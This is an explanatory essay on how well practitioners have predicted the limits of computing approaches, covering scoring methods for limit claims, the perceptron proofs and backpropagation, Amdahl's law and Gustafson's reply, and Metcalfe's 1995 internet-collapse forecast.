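# How well have experienced practitioners predicted the limits of new computing approaches?

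## What a prediction of a limit says, and who makes it

New computing approaches tend to attract predictions about their limits. Many come from practitioners, meaning people who have spent years building or running systems in a technical field, rather than from commentators or professional forecasters. Since the 1960s, practitioners have predicted the limits of neural networks, parallel computers, the internet, machine translation, computer vision and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these predictions held and others failed badly.

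Suppose a programmer with thirty years' experience says language models will soon stop improving, and a listener who has never written software must decide how much weight to give that prediction. The programmer knows far more about code than the listener does. But the prediction is about how language models will change as their makers put more money and effort into them, and thirty years of writing code may have taught the programmer a lot about that or almost nothing.

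In *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026), a programmer cites more than two decades of nearly daily programming in support of the title's claim. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini describes being a sceptic among San Francisco's AI alignment researchers but "the crazy one" among average programmers. Carlini also lists ways progress could stall, such as a shortage of training data, computing power or funding, or a hard limit in the method itself.

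### Neural networks, training and benchmarks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a connection strength called a weight, combines the results and passes a number on. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. The network attempts an example, and a procedure measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network that handles images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, even though no programmer described either.

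Data are the examples a network learns from. Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation available to train and run it. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers call this first stage of training pretraining. In the second stage, post-training, they often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for bad ones. A shortage that slows one stage does not necessarily slow the other.

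A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to compare systems. Scores on one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. A score near 100 has little room to rise even if the models improve, so when scores level off, it may only mean that the test has become too easy to measure further progress. High scores can also mislead, because test problems leave out many of the complications of real work.

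### Four kinds of limit claim

A limit claim is a prediction that a computing approach cannot do something, will level off, will not arrive by some date, or will never repay its cost. A computing approach is a general way of getting computers to do a task, such as hand-written rules or neural networks. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
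|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | A method that sorts lists only by comparing pairs of items cannot sort every list of n items in fewer than roughly n log n comparisons. | A flaw in the proof |
| Ceiling | A speech recogniser built from hand-written rules will always get at least one word in ten wrong. | One such recogniser that does better on the same test |
| Not by a given date | No computer will interpret live speech as well as a professional before 2035. | Success in 2034 |
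| Not worth the cost | Software could check every invoice, but clerks will always be cheaper. | A system that does the job for less |

The sorting claim is a theorem, so engineering can't overturn it, but it applies only to methods that sort by comparing pairs. The other three kinds depend on what happens in the world, and people in conversation switch between all four without noticing.

"Scaling is running out" is ambiguous in this way. Scaling means building AI with ever more data and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, recounts that in November 2026 a panel of twelve experts convened by Stanford University judged that scaling was short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models cost too much. That combines a claim about a ceiling with a claim about cost. The panel expected the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller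 models and more time to reason, so it was not predicting a general halt. Its view is compatible with Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), from the same university, which opens by observing that AI "continues to advance rapidly".

Someone who says "the models have stopped improving" can be right about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but wrong about what the models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

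### Who makes the claim

A builder is someone who works on the new approach itself, such as a person who trains language models. Builders see failed experiments and unreleased systems. They also see the early part of a training run, which can indicate how the rest will go. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in a reinforcement-learning run and extended it to 100,000. The later measurements fell close to the curve. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies publish little about how they develop their most advanced models.

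Builders do not all see the same evidence, however, because some improvements do little in small experiments and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures, in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. A university researcher on a modest budget could test that design, find almost no gain, and honestly report that the idea was exhausted.

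Working closely on a system does not guarantee good judgement about it either. MacKenzie (1998) proposed in *The Certainty Trough* that people who produce technical knowledge are more alert to its weak points than people who are committed to it but did not produce it. Lahsen tested that idea by observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. The study covers only climate science, but it is a reason to check what builders say about their systems. Another reason is that builders have careers and money at stake.

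A rival builder uses an older or competing approach to the same task, such as someone writing grammar rules for machine translation when statistical systems appear. Rival builders know where the task is hard and which cases every earlier system got wrong. But they are poorly placed to judge whether a fault in the new approach is permanent or will be fixed in two years, and they too have something to lose.

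Task experts are people skilled at the work the machine is meant to do, such as translators, radiologists, mathematicians or, where a language model writes code, programmers. They are often the best judges of a system's present output, and may catch errors that no benchmark tests for. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, draws on experience of building with AI to argue that creating code has become much cheaper, but that engineers cannot delegate understanding it. Examining the current system once, however, doesn't show task experts how fast such systems are improving. To measure that, they would have to repeat the same set of test jobs with each new release.

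Engineers of related systems work on technology such as databases, chips or products that run on top of language models. They can observe costs, breakdowns and how neighbouring technologies matured, but they have to reason about the new approach by analogy. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, a developer compares language models with the "automatic programming" that Fred Brooks discussed in *No Silver Bullet*, and cites David Parnas's remark that the term had always been a euphemism for using a higher-level programming language. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much language models resemble those earlier tools, which engineers cannot judge from experience with the earlier tools alone.

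Rival builders, task experts and engineers of related systems have adjacent experience, meaning they have worked close to the new approach but not on it. One person can fill several roles. Ewerlöf, for example, has also built products on language models. The programmer with thirty years' experience is a task expert and perhaps an engineer of related systems, but not a builder.

### How to score a claim

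Scoring a prediction of a limit requires its exact wording, its date, its horizon (the period it covers) and the outcome. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept such a record in public since 1 January 2018. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, uses three labels: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. He keeps the original wording and changes only the outcomes column. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that a later set of ten-year predictions does not cover what happens after 1 January 2036.

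Exact wording matters because a prediction can sound like a claim about a limit without being one. One of Brooks's 2018 predictions was that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was over. Such stories can appear while deep learning is still improving, so a correct score on that prediction reflects only what the press published. A "no earlier than" prediction also counts as correct if the event never happens. Brooks concedes this in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* about his entries on settling Mars, which now look wildly optimistic to him but will probably be judged "not wrong". A series of correct "no earlier than" predictions therefore shows that the speaker was not too pessimistic, but not that the dates were accurate.

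It can also be hard to judge whether a prediction came true. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis, meaning cars with no human help, would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo's taxis have no driver on board, but remote staff can tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation. Brooks decided to count such services, which made his prediction easier to refute, and still marked it correct in mid-2026, about eighteen months early. A strict scorer would record the result under both definitions and leave the entry open until 2028 begins, because an earlier verdict relies on a forecast of the remaining months.

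Many limit claims give no date. If the speaker gave a period elsewhere in the same text, that period applies. If the claim says "soon", the scorer should decide how many years that means before looking at what happened. Five years is a fair reading in computing, but if the verdict would differ between five years and ten, the claim is best left unresolved. A claim with no time limit, such as "this method can never do that", can be refuted at any time but can't be confirmed without a proof, so until then the scorer can only record how long it has stood. Claims too vague to score belong in a separate count, because dropping them would distort the speaker's record.

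### The boundary problem

In *RANT* (2026), a veteran programmer calls the barrier now facing AI "insurmountable" unless someone makes a so far unknown discovery. If AI then keeps improving, the programmer can always say that whatever improved it was the discovery. The same problem arises whenever an approach passes its predicted limit only after someone has modified it, because a scorer must then decide whether it is still the same approach.

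The printing of computer chips supplies an unusually well-documented case. Optical lithography projects a circuit pattern through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating, and the finest detail it can print follows a simple formula:

finest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture is a measure of lens size, and k is a constant that accounts for the quality of the optics and the chemistry of the coating. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how experts in the late 1970s calculated the limit. They took k to be about 1.0, the shortest practical wavelength to be 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and the largest useful aperture to be 0.167, which gives a limit of 1.44 microns. They chose the aperture figure partly because a larger lens has a shallower zone of sharp focus, and chip makers wanted that zone to be three times as deep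 as the finest detail was wide. The experts expected machines using X-rays or electron beams, which have much smaller wavelengths, to take over before the end of the decade.

The formula was correct, but the values put into it changed. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese firms with long experience in optics, entered the business and made lenses that earlier experts had thought impossible. Their experience in a related field was worth more here than experience in the industry. Chip makers learned to work with a zone of focus only as deep as the detail was wide, which allowed apertures up to 0.50 and details of 0.48 microns. Better coatings and tighter process control then brought k down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in more controlled conditions. By 1994 experts put the limit near 0.2 microns. Henderson concluded that the early figure applied to one design of machine used in one way, and that the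 industry had mistaken it for a law of physics.

Ceilings measured in AI have the same character. Khatri and colleagues modelled the share of mathematics problems a language model solves, R, as a function of the computing power C spent on reinforcement learning:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, B sets how steeply the curve climbs, and C_mid is the point at which half the gain has been reached. A builder who reports a ceiling is reporting on a particular recipe. A small repair, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), ten training runs on very small models gave fitted ceilings from 0.12 to 0.47, with higher ceilings where pretraining had gone better. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) points out that nobody can observe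 the true ceiling, so these values are also estimates.

Whether a predicted limit has been broken depends on which changes make an approach a new one, so it is sensible to give each prediction two verdicts. The narrow verdict covers the system as the speaker described it in the argument, holding fixed whatever the speaker held fixed. The broad verdict covers what the speaker's words led a listener to expect of the approach under its ordinary name. If a modified system later exceeds the limit, that counts against the broad claim as long as specialists still use that name and the system still works by the same basic means. If a different approach does the job instead, the claim about the old one stands. An exception stated in an "unless" clause counts only if the speaker described it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

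By this rule, the lithography experts were right about machines of the 1978 design, which did not print finer than 1.44 microns, but wrong about optical lithography in general, which did. The Stanford panel named the changes it expected, so progress through longer reasoning does not count against its claim about scaling, but large and affordable gains from more data and computing power would. The programmer with thirty years' experience predicted, without conditions, that language models would soon stop improving. That prediction will have failed if systems that people still call language models are clearly better in five years, however their makers improved them.

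## Neural networks: a theorem about small networks applied to large ones

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published proofs about what a simple kind of neural network cannot do. The proofs were correct but did not cover larger networks. Many researchers nevertheless took them to mean that neural networks in general were a dead end, and that view prevailed until the mid-1980s.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

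Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that would learn to classify patterns. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the version his team built, the Mark 1, which had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. Randomly placed wires connected the sensors to 512 association units. Each unit took input from up to 40 sensors and fired when its combined input reached a threshold. The association units fed eight response units through connections whose weights electric motors could raise or lower. Only this last set of connections could learn, which is why researchers call the perceptron a single-layer network.

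The team trained it by adjusting these weights whenever it gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that this procedure always succeeds in a finite number of steps if some setting of the weights solves the task.

The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the perceptron project, publicised it before the machine was built. At a press event the Office held in Washington in July 1958, Rosenblatt demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. It judged correctly in 97 of 100 trials whether a square was on the left or the right of its field. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also reported Rosenblatt as saying that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was one more step away, though a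 difficult one.

The demonstration was a weak basis for such forecasts. Olazaran points out that a perceptron grouped shapes by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size placed at random. Rosenblatt acknowledged this weakness in his technical papers and later compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

### What a single unit cannot compute

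Take one threshold unit with two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and fires if the total is at least θ, its threshold. Suppose it should fire when exactly one input is on, a function that logicians call exclusive-or. The weights must then satisfy four conditions:

- Both inputs off, so the unit must not fire: 0 < θ
- Only the first input on, so it must fire: w₁ ≥ θ
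- Only the second input on, so it must fire: w₂ ≥ θ
- Both inputs on, so it must not fire: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must exceed θ, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no weights can satisfy all the conditions, however long the network is trained.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. It receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both are on. The output unit also receives both inputs with weight 1, receives the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

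| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total reaching the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Specialists knew the limits of single-layer networks well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate their weakness and noted that layered networks could compute any logical function. But Hawkins wrote that nobody had found a general rule for teaching the layers between input and output.

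### What Minsky and Papert proved

A full perceptron can do more than a single threshold unit, because its association units can detect combinations of points before the final weighted sum. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, therefore measured how much of the picture each association unit has to read. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points on which any one association unit depends. They let each unit compute any function of its points, so they had to restrict what it could read. Otherwise, a single unit could read the whole retina and do the entire task.

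Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of dark points on the retina is odd, only if at least one association unit reads every point, however large the retina is. With two points, parity is exclusive-or. In outline, suppose a perceptron computes parity on n points and each of its association units reads at most k of them. Rearranging the points does not change how many are dark, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements gives a perceptron that still works. Its total depends only on the number of dark points, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. That total must be above the threshold when m is odd and below it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

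A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. One example has three long parallel bars, with a short upright at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both uprights point up, the bottom bar is loose, and if both point down, the top bar is loose. If one points up and the other down, the figure is connected. A perceptron whose association units each receive input from only a small circle of the retina can't classify all these figures correctly. Starting with both uprights pointing up, flipping either one connects the figure, so it must raise the perceptron's total enough to cross the threshold. Because no unit covers both ends, flipping both uprights adds the two increases together, and the perceptron wrongly accepts a figure in two pieces. The contradiction is the same as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

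Minsky and Papert extended the result to perceptrons that limit how many points each association unit reads, instead of how far apart those points are. They found that on a retina of 100 by 100 points, some association units would have to read many hundreds of points each. Ordinary computer programs, though, could test for parity or connectedness easily. But perceptrons can tell whether a figure is convex (has no dents or holes) with association units that read only three points each.

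### What they guessed about more layers

Minsky and Papert wrote little about networks with several layers of adjustable connections. In one remark, which Quotewise reproduces, they said that limiting the order at every layer still limits the order of the whole network. But that limit rises steeply with depth. If each unit reads ten units in the layer below, a unit in the second layer can depend on 100 points and one in the third on 1,000.

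In a famous passage, Minsky and Papert praised several features of the perceptron, including its learning theorem, but saw "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over" to networks with many layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was "that the extension is sterile", and in the same sentence they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They did not say how long they expected it to hold. They suggested that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, meaning a guarantee of successful learning like Rosenblatt's, which could overturn it.

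People who quote the line often leave out this context. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the line "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology" and keeps the word "intuitive" but omits the invitation to prove the authors wrong.

The pessimistic argument that many readers took from the book runs as follows:

1. Single-layer networks of limited order cannot compute parity, connectedness and some other simple properties of a picture.
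2. More layers will not help in practice.
3. Researchers should therefore drop neural networks.

Minsky and Papert proved their claim about single-layer networks, but their claim about networks with more layers was a guess. Their conclusion depends on that guess, and on the assumption that a machine for recognising patterns should be able to compute parity and connectedness. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, attacked that assumption in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and can hardly tell by eye which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected.

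### Why the guess looked reasonable

By 1969 three groups of builders had tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, but none had found a reliable method. Rosenblatt had sketched a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962 but had no theory of how well it would perform. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had a procedure that worked in small experiments but no general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they had tried repeatedly and never succeeded. The third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, had the same trouble.

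Existing networks also performed poorly. Minsky and Papert called the results of the many perceptron projects "generally disappointing" and observed that the machines got much worse as tasks got harder. Rosenblatt himself published a list of fifteen open problems, and wrote that almost no one had made progress on separating a figure from its background. Hardware was another obstacle, as the Mark 1 filled a room but had only 512 adjustable weights. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a larger machine would have been pointless at the time because "the means of implementation were not there". The data and computing power that made neural networks widely useful arrived decades later, as a 2012 image-recognition contest showed.

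Some of the builders who gave up on neural networks made a much narrower claim than the one that later became famous. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute recalled thinking in about 1965 that networks would be useful some day, but that his group had taken them about as far as it could. He was judging the next few years of his own group's work, and he turned out to be right.

### Backpropagation

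Training a hidden layer is hard because the correct outputs are known only for the output units. A hidden unit affects the answer only through other units, so there is no known value its own output should have. Early builders made training harder by using units whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A small change in a weight usually has no effect on such a unit's output, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

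In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method that deals with both difficulties, known as backpropagation. They replaced the jump with a smooth curve. If s is a unit's weighted input, its output in the simplest version is

o = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The slope of this curve is o(1 − o), which shows how much a small change in the input would change the output. The network processes an example, and the method then works backwards from the errors:

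- Error signal of an output unit with target t: δ = o(1 − o)(t − o)
- Error signal of a hidden unit: δ = o(1 − o) × the sum, over the units it feeds, of connection weight × that unit's δ
- Change to a weight: learning rate × δ of the receiving unit × output of the sending unit

A hidden unit thus receives a share of each output unit's error in proportion to the weight connecting them. With more layers, the same calculation continues backwards one layer at a time.

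A network trained this way learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training steps, and another learned parity for four inputs after 45,200. The method can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams conceded that they could not guarantee the method would succeed, but reported that it worked in nearly every case they tried. They claimed to have answered Minsky and Papert's challenge.

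They had disproved the guess without finding the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had imagined. The 1969 theorems still hold. For example, a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or. Under the rule for narrow and broad verdicts, the claim about limited single-layer networks was right, and the claim people drew from it about neural networks in general was wrong. The error took seventeen years to become clear, so a scorer who took the broad claim to cover only five years would have marked it correct.

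Much of the method existed earlier in other fields. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a mathematically similar procedure for control engineering in 1969, the year of *Perceptrons*. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed an equivalent technique in the early 1970s. Werbos told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, presented it as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and met with no interest. In a separate interview, Minsky remembered the idea without being told of Werbos's account, and said he had thought it impractical because it learned slowly and would get stuck. Both men were recalling events from almost twenty years earlier, but they agreed on the main point. Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the technique to forecasting in political science instead.

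### How the proofs came to close the question

In 1989, Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved to find out why a book about single-layer networks had been taken as evidence against all neural networks. The interviews show that the book came too late to have started the decline in neural network research. Widrow had already moved to adaptive filters, and the Stanford Research Institute group had turned to robotics by about 1966. But Minsky's objections had circulated at conferences since the late 1950s and may have contributed to these departures.

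Money was part of the dispute. Minsky said that perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" when he and Papert began their study. Minsky and Papert belonged to the competing school of symbolic AI, which represented knowledge as symbols and rules in ordinary computer programs. Both had earlier worked on neural networks, so they knew the approach they criticised unusually well. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, a branch of the US Defense Department, favoured symbolic AI and could give a project millions of dollars. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his agency's grants were nearer $40,000 or $50,000. Rosenblatt never secured the larger sums, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

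The main groups had gone and funding had moved elsewhere, so Block's review was the only substantial reply from Rosenblatt's side. Olazaran concludes that the step from single-layer limits to abandoning neural networks was social rather than logical. The step was plainly not logical, but whether it was social is harder to judge, because Olazaran starts from the view that technical superiority results from how a scientific dispute ends and so cannot explain the ending. That view leaves little room for the simplest explanation, that builders left because their networks did not work, which several of the interviews support.

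The pessimism may also have lasted because it discouraged research that might have disproved it. Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those", and that no significant one appeared for the next ten years. Because few people were trying, the lack of progress in the 1970s is weak evidence that progress was impossible.

### The authors' defence

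Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, who stood for neural networks. He admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that he had wanted to stop money going to applications he considered misleading. But he maintained that their book, *Perceptrons*, had proved much less than people thought, and that more than half of it described surprising things perceptrons could do. He blamed a culture in which AI researchers wanted a single verdict on each kind of machine and so treated the book as proof that all neural networks were bad.

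Papert also recalled that turning his and Minsky's hunches about perceptrons into proofs sometimes took years, and that some hunches turned out to be seriously flawed. This is a good reason to distrust the "sterile" judgement. They had only intuition about networks with many layers, and their intuitions had needed checking even for single-layer perceptrons, which they knew as well as anyone.

Their main defence in 1988 was that the new networks had solved only toy problems and would "scale very badly". They had similarly warned in 1969 about experimenters who ignored difficulties that appear only when a small model grows to a useful size. The training figures for parity partly supported them, since going from two inputs to four multiplied the number of steps by about twenty. But parity is an unusual task because changing any one input reverses the answer, whereas changing one point in a photograph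 rarely changes what it shows. Networks trained by backpropagation later handled photographs and then language at enormous scale, so the warning was wrong for the tasks that people most wanted machines to do.

Papert added that the demonstrations of the 1980s could have run on the computers of 1970 "with ease". If so, slow computers did not prevent anyone from testing the guess about more layers, although they did keep the results from being useful. Minsky explained the change differently to Olazaran. He said that in the 1960s learning "efficiently" meant learning in a few thousand trials, and that by 1989 a million trials was "not so bad". On that reading, the judgement was about how much computation learning required, and more computing power could overturn it without any new idea. However, the 1969 passage does not mention an amount of computation or a number of trials.

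## Parallel computers and the internet: limits calculated with one quantity held fixed

Two years before *Perceptrons*, Gene Amdahl of IBM argued against computers with many processors. As with Minsky and Papert's proofs, the mathematics was right, but people applied it where it did not fit. Amdahl held the size of the job constant while adding processors. Bob Metcalfe, who predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse, assumed that traffic would grow but the capacity to carry it would not. The telephone engineers who rejected packet switching in the 1960s kept assuming that computing was expensive.

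### Amdahl's case against many processors

Amdahl (1967) was replying to an earlier claim about limits. He wrote that for over a decade "prophets" had maintained that the single computer had reached its limits and that only many computers working together could bring large gains. He thought that the single processor still had room to improve and that using many computers together had a serious obstacle.

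Some steps in a program have to wait for the result of an earlier step, so extra processors can't speed them up. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one processor, and let s be the share of that time spent on this serial part. At best, N processors divide the remaining 1 − s equally among themselves. The job then takes s + (1 − s) ÷ N, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

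If serial work takes up 5 percent of a program's running time on one processor, then on 1,024 processors that part still takes 0.05 of the original time, and the rest takes 0.95 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0009. The total is about 0.0509, so the machine is 19.6 times as fast as a single processor. Adding more processors hardly helps, because even an unlimited number could not raise the speedup above 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

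Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, although the 1967 paper contains no equations. Amdahl used statistics on how computers spent their time. About 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had barely changed in ten years, and this work looked sequential to him. He thought a dedicated machine might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it to 20 percent would limit the speedup to 5 times, and cutting it to a third, or about 13 percent, would limit the speedup to about 7.5 times. These figures roughly match the limit of five to seven times that he stated.

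He also estimated that the uneven boundaries and varying materials in real physical problems would slow a parallel machine by a further factor of about three to ten. He cited survey data in which a computer's performance rose with the square of its price, so that doubling the hardware in a single system should quadruple its performance. By contrast, he estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and deliver only 1.8 times the performance.

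The Illiac IV, the most ambitious parallel machine of the period, seemed to prove him right. It was designed to use many processing units that all executed a single stream of instructions. According to *Historical Perspective*, a textbook account of early parallel machines, its cost rose from an estimated $8 million in 1966 to $31 million by 1972, although the builders had completed only a quarter of it. That quarter reached at most 15 million arithmetic operations per second. The forecast for the full machine had been 1,000 million, so a quarter of it should have reached about 250 million.

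### Gustafson's reply

In 1986 Alan Karp, also of IBM, offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on one processor. In *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, Denning (1988) points out that a limit of 200 corresponds to a serial share of half a percent, and thinks Karp wanted to encourage people to exceed that limit. Three researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, won the money in March 1988 with a 1,024-processor machine.

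One of them, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs the same job on machines of different sizes. Users decide how long they are willing to wait and then enlarge the job to fill the time, for instance by dividing a simulated object into a finer grid. The serial work, such as loading the program, takes about as long as before, while the parallel work grows with the machine. Let s′ be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. A single processor would need s′ for the serial part and N times as long for everything else, which gives

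scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

With s′ at 5 percent and 1,024 processors, the answer is about 973 instead of 20.

Both formulas are correct, and they give the same speedup when the serial share is measured the same way. Amdahl's s is the serial part's share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson's s′ is its share on all 1,024. In the second example, one processor would need about 973 units of time for the enlarged job and would spend 0.05 of a unit on the serial part, so s is about 0.00005, and Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 973. Denning explained that both measures follow from Amdahl's law under different assumptions about the size of the problem, although newspapers suggested that Sandia had disproved a basic law of computing.

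Gustafson reported scaled speedups of 1,021 for stresses in a beam, 1,020 for waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988), the full account, gives a range of 1,009 to 1,020. The enlarged jobs did not fit in a single processor's memory, so nobody timed them on one. The largest wave problem needed 340 megabytes, and each processor had half a megabyte. The team instead measured the time that processors spent on work a single processor would not have had to do. If that came to 40 seconds in a job of 10,000 seconds, the processors were 99.6 percent efficient, which for 1,024 processors is a speedup of 1,020.

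The team also ran jobs small enough for one processor. These jobs took 4 to 30 hours on one processor and ran 502 to 637 times faster on the whole machine. This result is stronger evidence against Amdahl's estimate than the scaled figures are, because the size of the job did not change. It implies a serial share of 0.1 percent or less, under a hundredth of the 13 percent that Amdahl considered barely attainable. The programmers worked hard to achieve this. For example, they combined many small messages between processors into a few large ones and sent them while other work continued.

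| Amdahl's premise | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The serial part of a job limits its speedup. | It held, and it is a matter of arithmetic. |
| The serial part is at least about 13 percent. | It failed for the Sandia programs, even on jobs of fixed size. |
| The job stays the same size on a larger machine (unstated). | It failed for users who wanted more detail, but holds for those who want the same answer sooner. |
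| Extra money buys more speed in one processor than in several. | It weakened once a complete processor fitted on a chip. Sandia's 1,024 chips together competed with conventional supercomputers. |

The Sandia problems suited a parallel machine unusually well because, in each one, a processor could take one region of space and exchange data only with its neighbours. Denning wrote that the results would clearly not extend to every problem, and gave the example of a program that finds outlines in separate pieces of a picture and then joins them. In the joining stage, processors whose pieces contain few outlines have nothing to do. The size of problem a machine can handle can also grow more slowly than its number of processors. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, four times as many processors can handle a problem only twice as large in the same time.

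Amdahl was right about a job of fixed size with the serial share he measured, and specialists still use his law. A columnist in HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) called himself "a big fan". Amdahl was wrong on the broader question, because parallel machines did become a good route to large-scale computing, and developers now train the leading AI models on them. Gustafson blamed misuse of the formula for a "mental block" against such machines. Denning's account is milder. He thought people outside computing research took the 1967 doubts as binding, while researchers with substantial government funding were already working on ways around them.

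### Metcalfe's prediction that the internet would collapse

Bob Metcalfe developed Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers within a building, at Xerox in 1973, and later founded the network equipment company 3Com. By 1995 he was writing a weekly column for the trade magazine *InfoWorld*. On 4 December he predicted that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. The 1995 Blog (2015) considers it the most spectacularly wrong prediction of that year.

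The database counts eleven reasons in the column. They fall roughly into four groups:

- Capacity: busy moments already choked the network, as when the jury in the O. J. Simpson trial gave its verdict. Elon University also records his complaint that TCP/IP, the set of rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, coped badly with overload. He expected local telephone monopolies to neglect faster home connections, and video to overwhelm the network if it worked at all.
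- Money: subscribers paid a flat fee however much they used, which he thought could never finance new capacity. Companies would find that nobody visited their web pages, and investors would be disappointed.
- Security: break-ins and losses of privacy would drive serious users away.
- Standards: rival companies would fight over the rules of the web, and a move to a new version of the internet's basic protocol would leave some systems unable to work with others.

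Metcalfe was right that the internet would be slow and would often break down in 1996, but his column gave no measure of a catastrophic collapse. He later used the gigalapse, a single outage in which users lose a billion hours of service. The worst outage he counted was at the internet provider America Online (AOL) in August 1996. South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse* reports that it affected 6.2 million customers for 19 hours, which comes to 118 million user-hours. That figure is too high, because few customers would have been online for all 19 hours, but even at that rate AOL would have had to stay down for almost a week to reach a billion. The same article mentions a 13-hour failure at Netcom, a provider with 400,000 subscribers, which comes to about 5 million user-hours.

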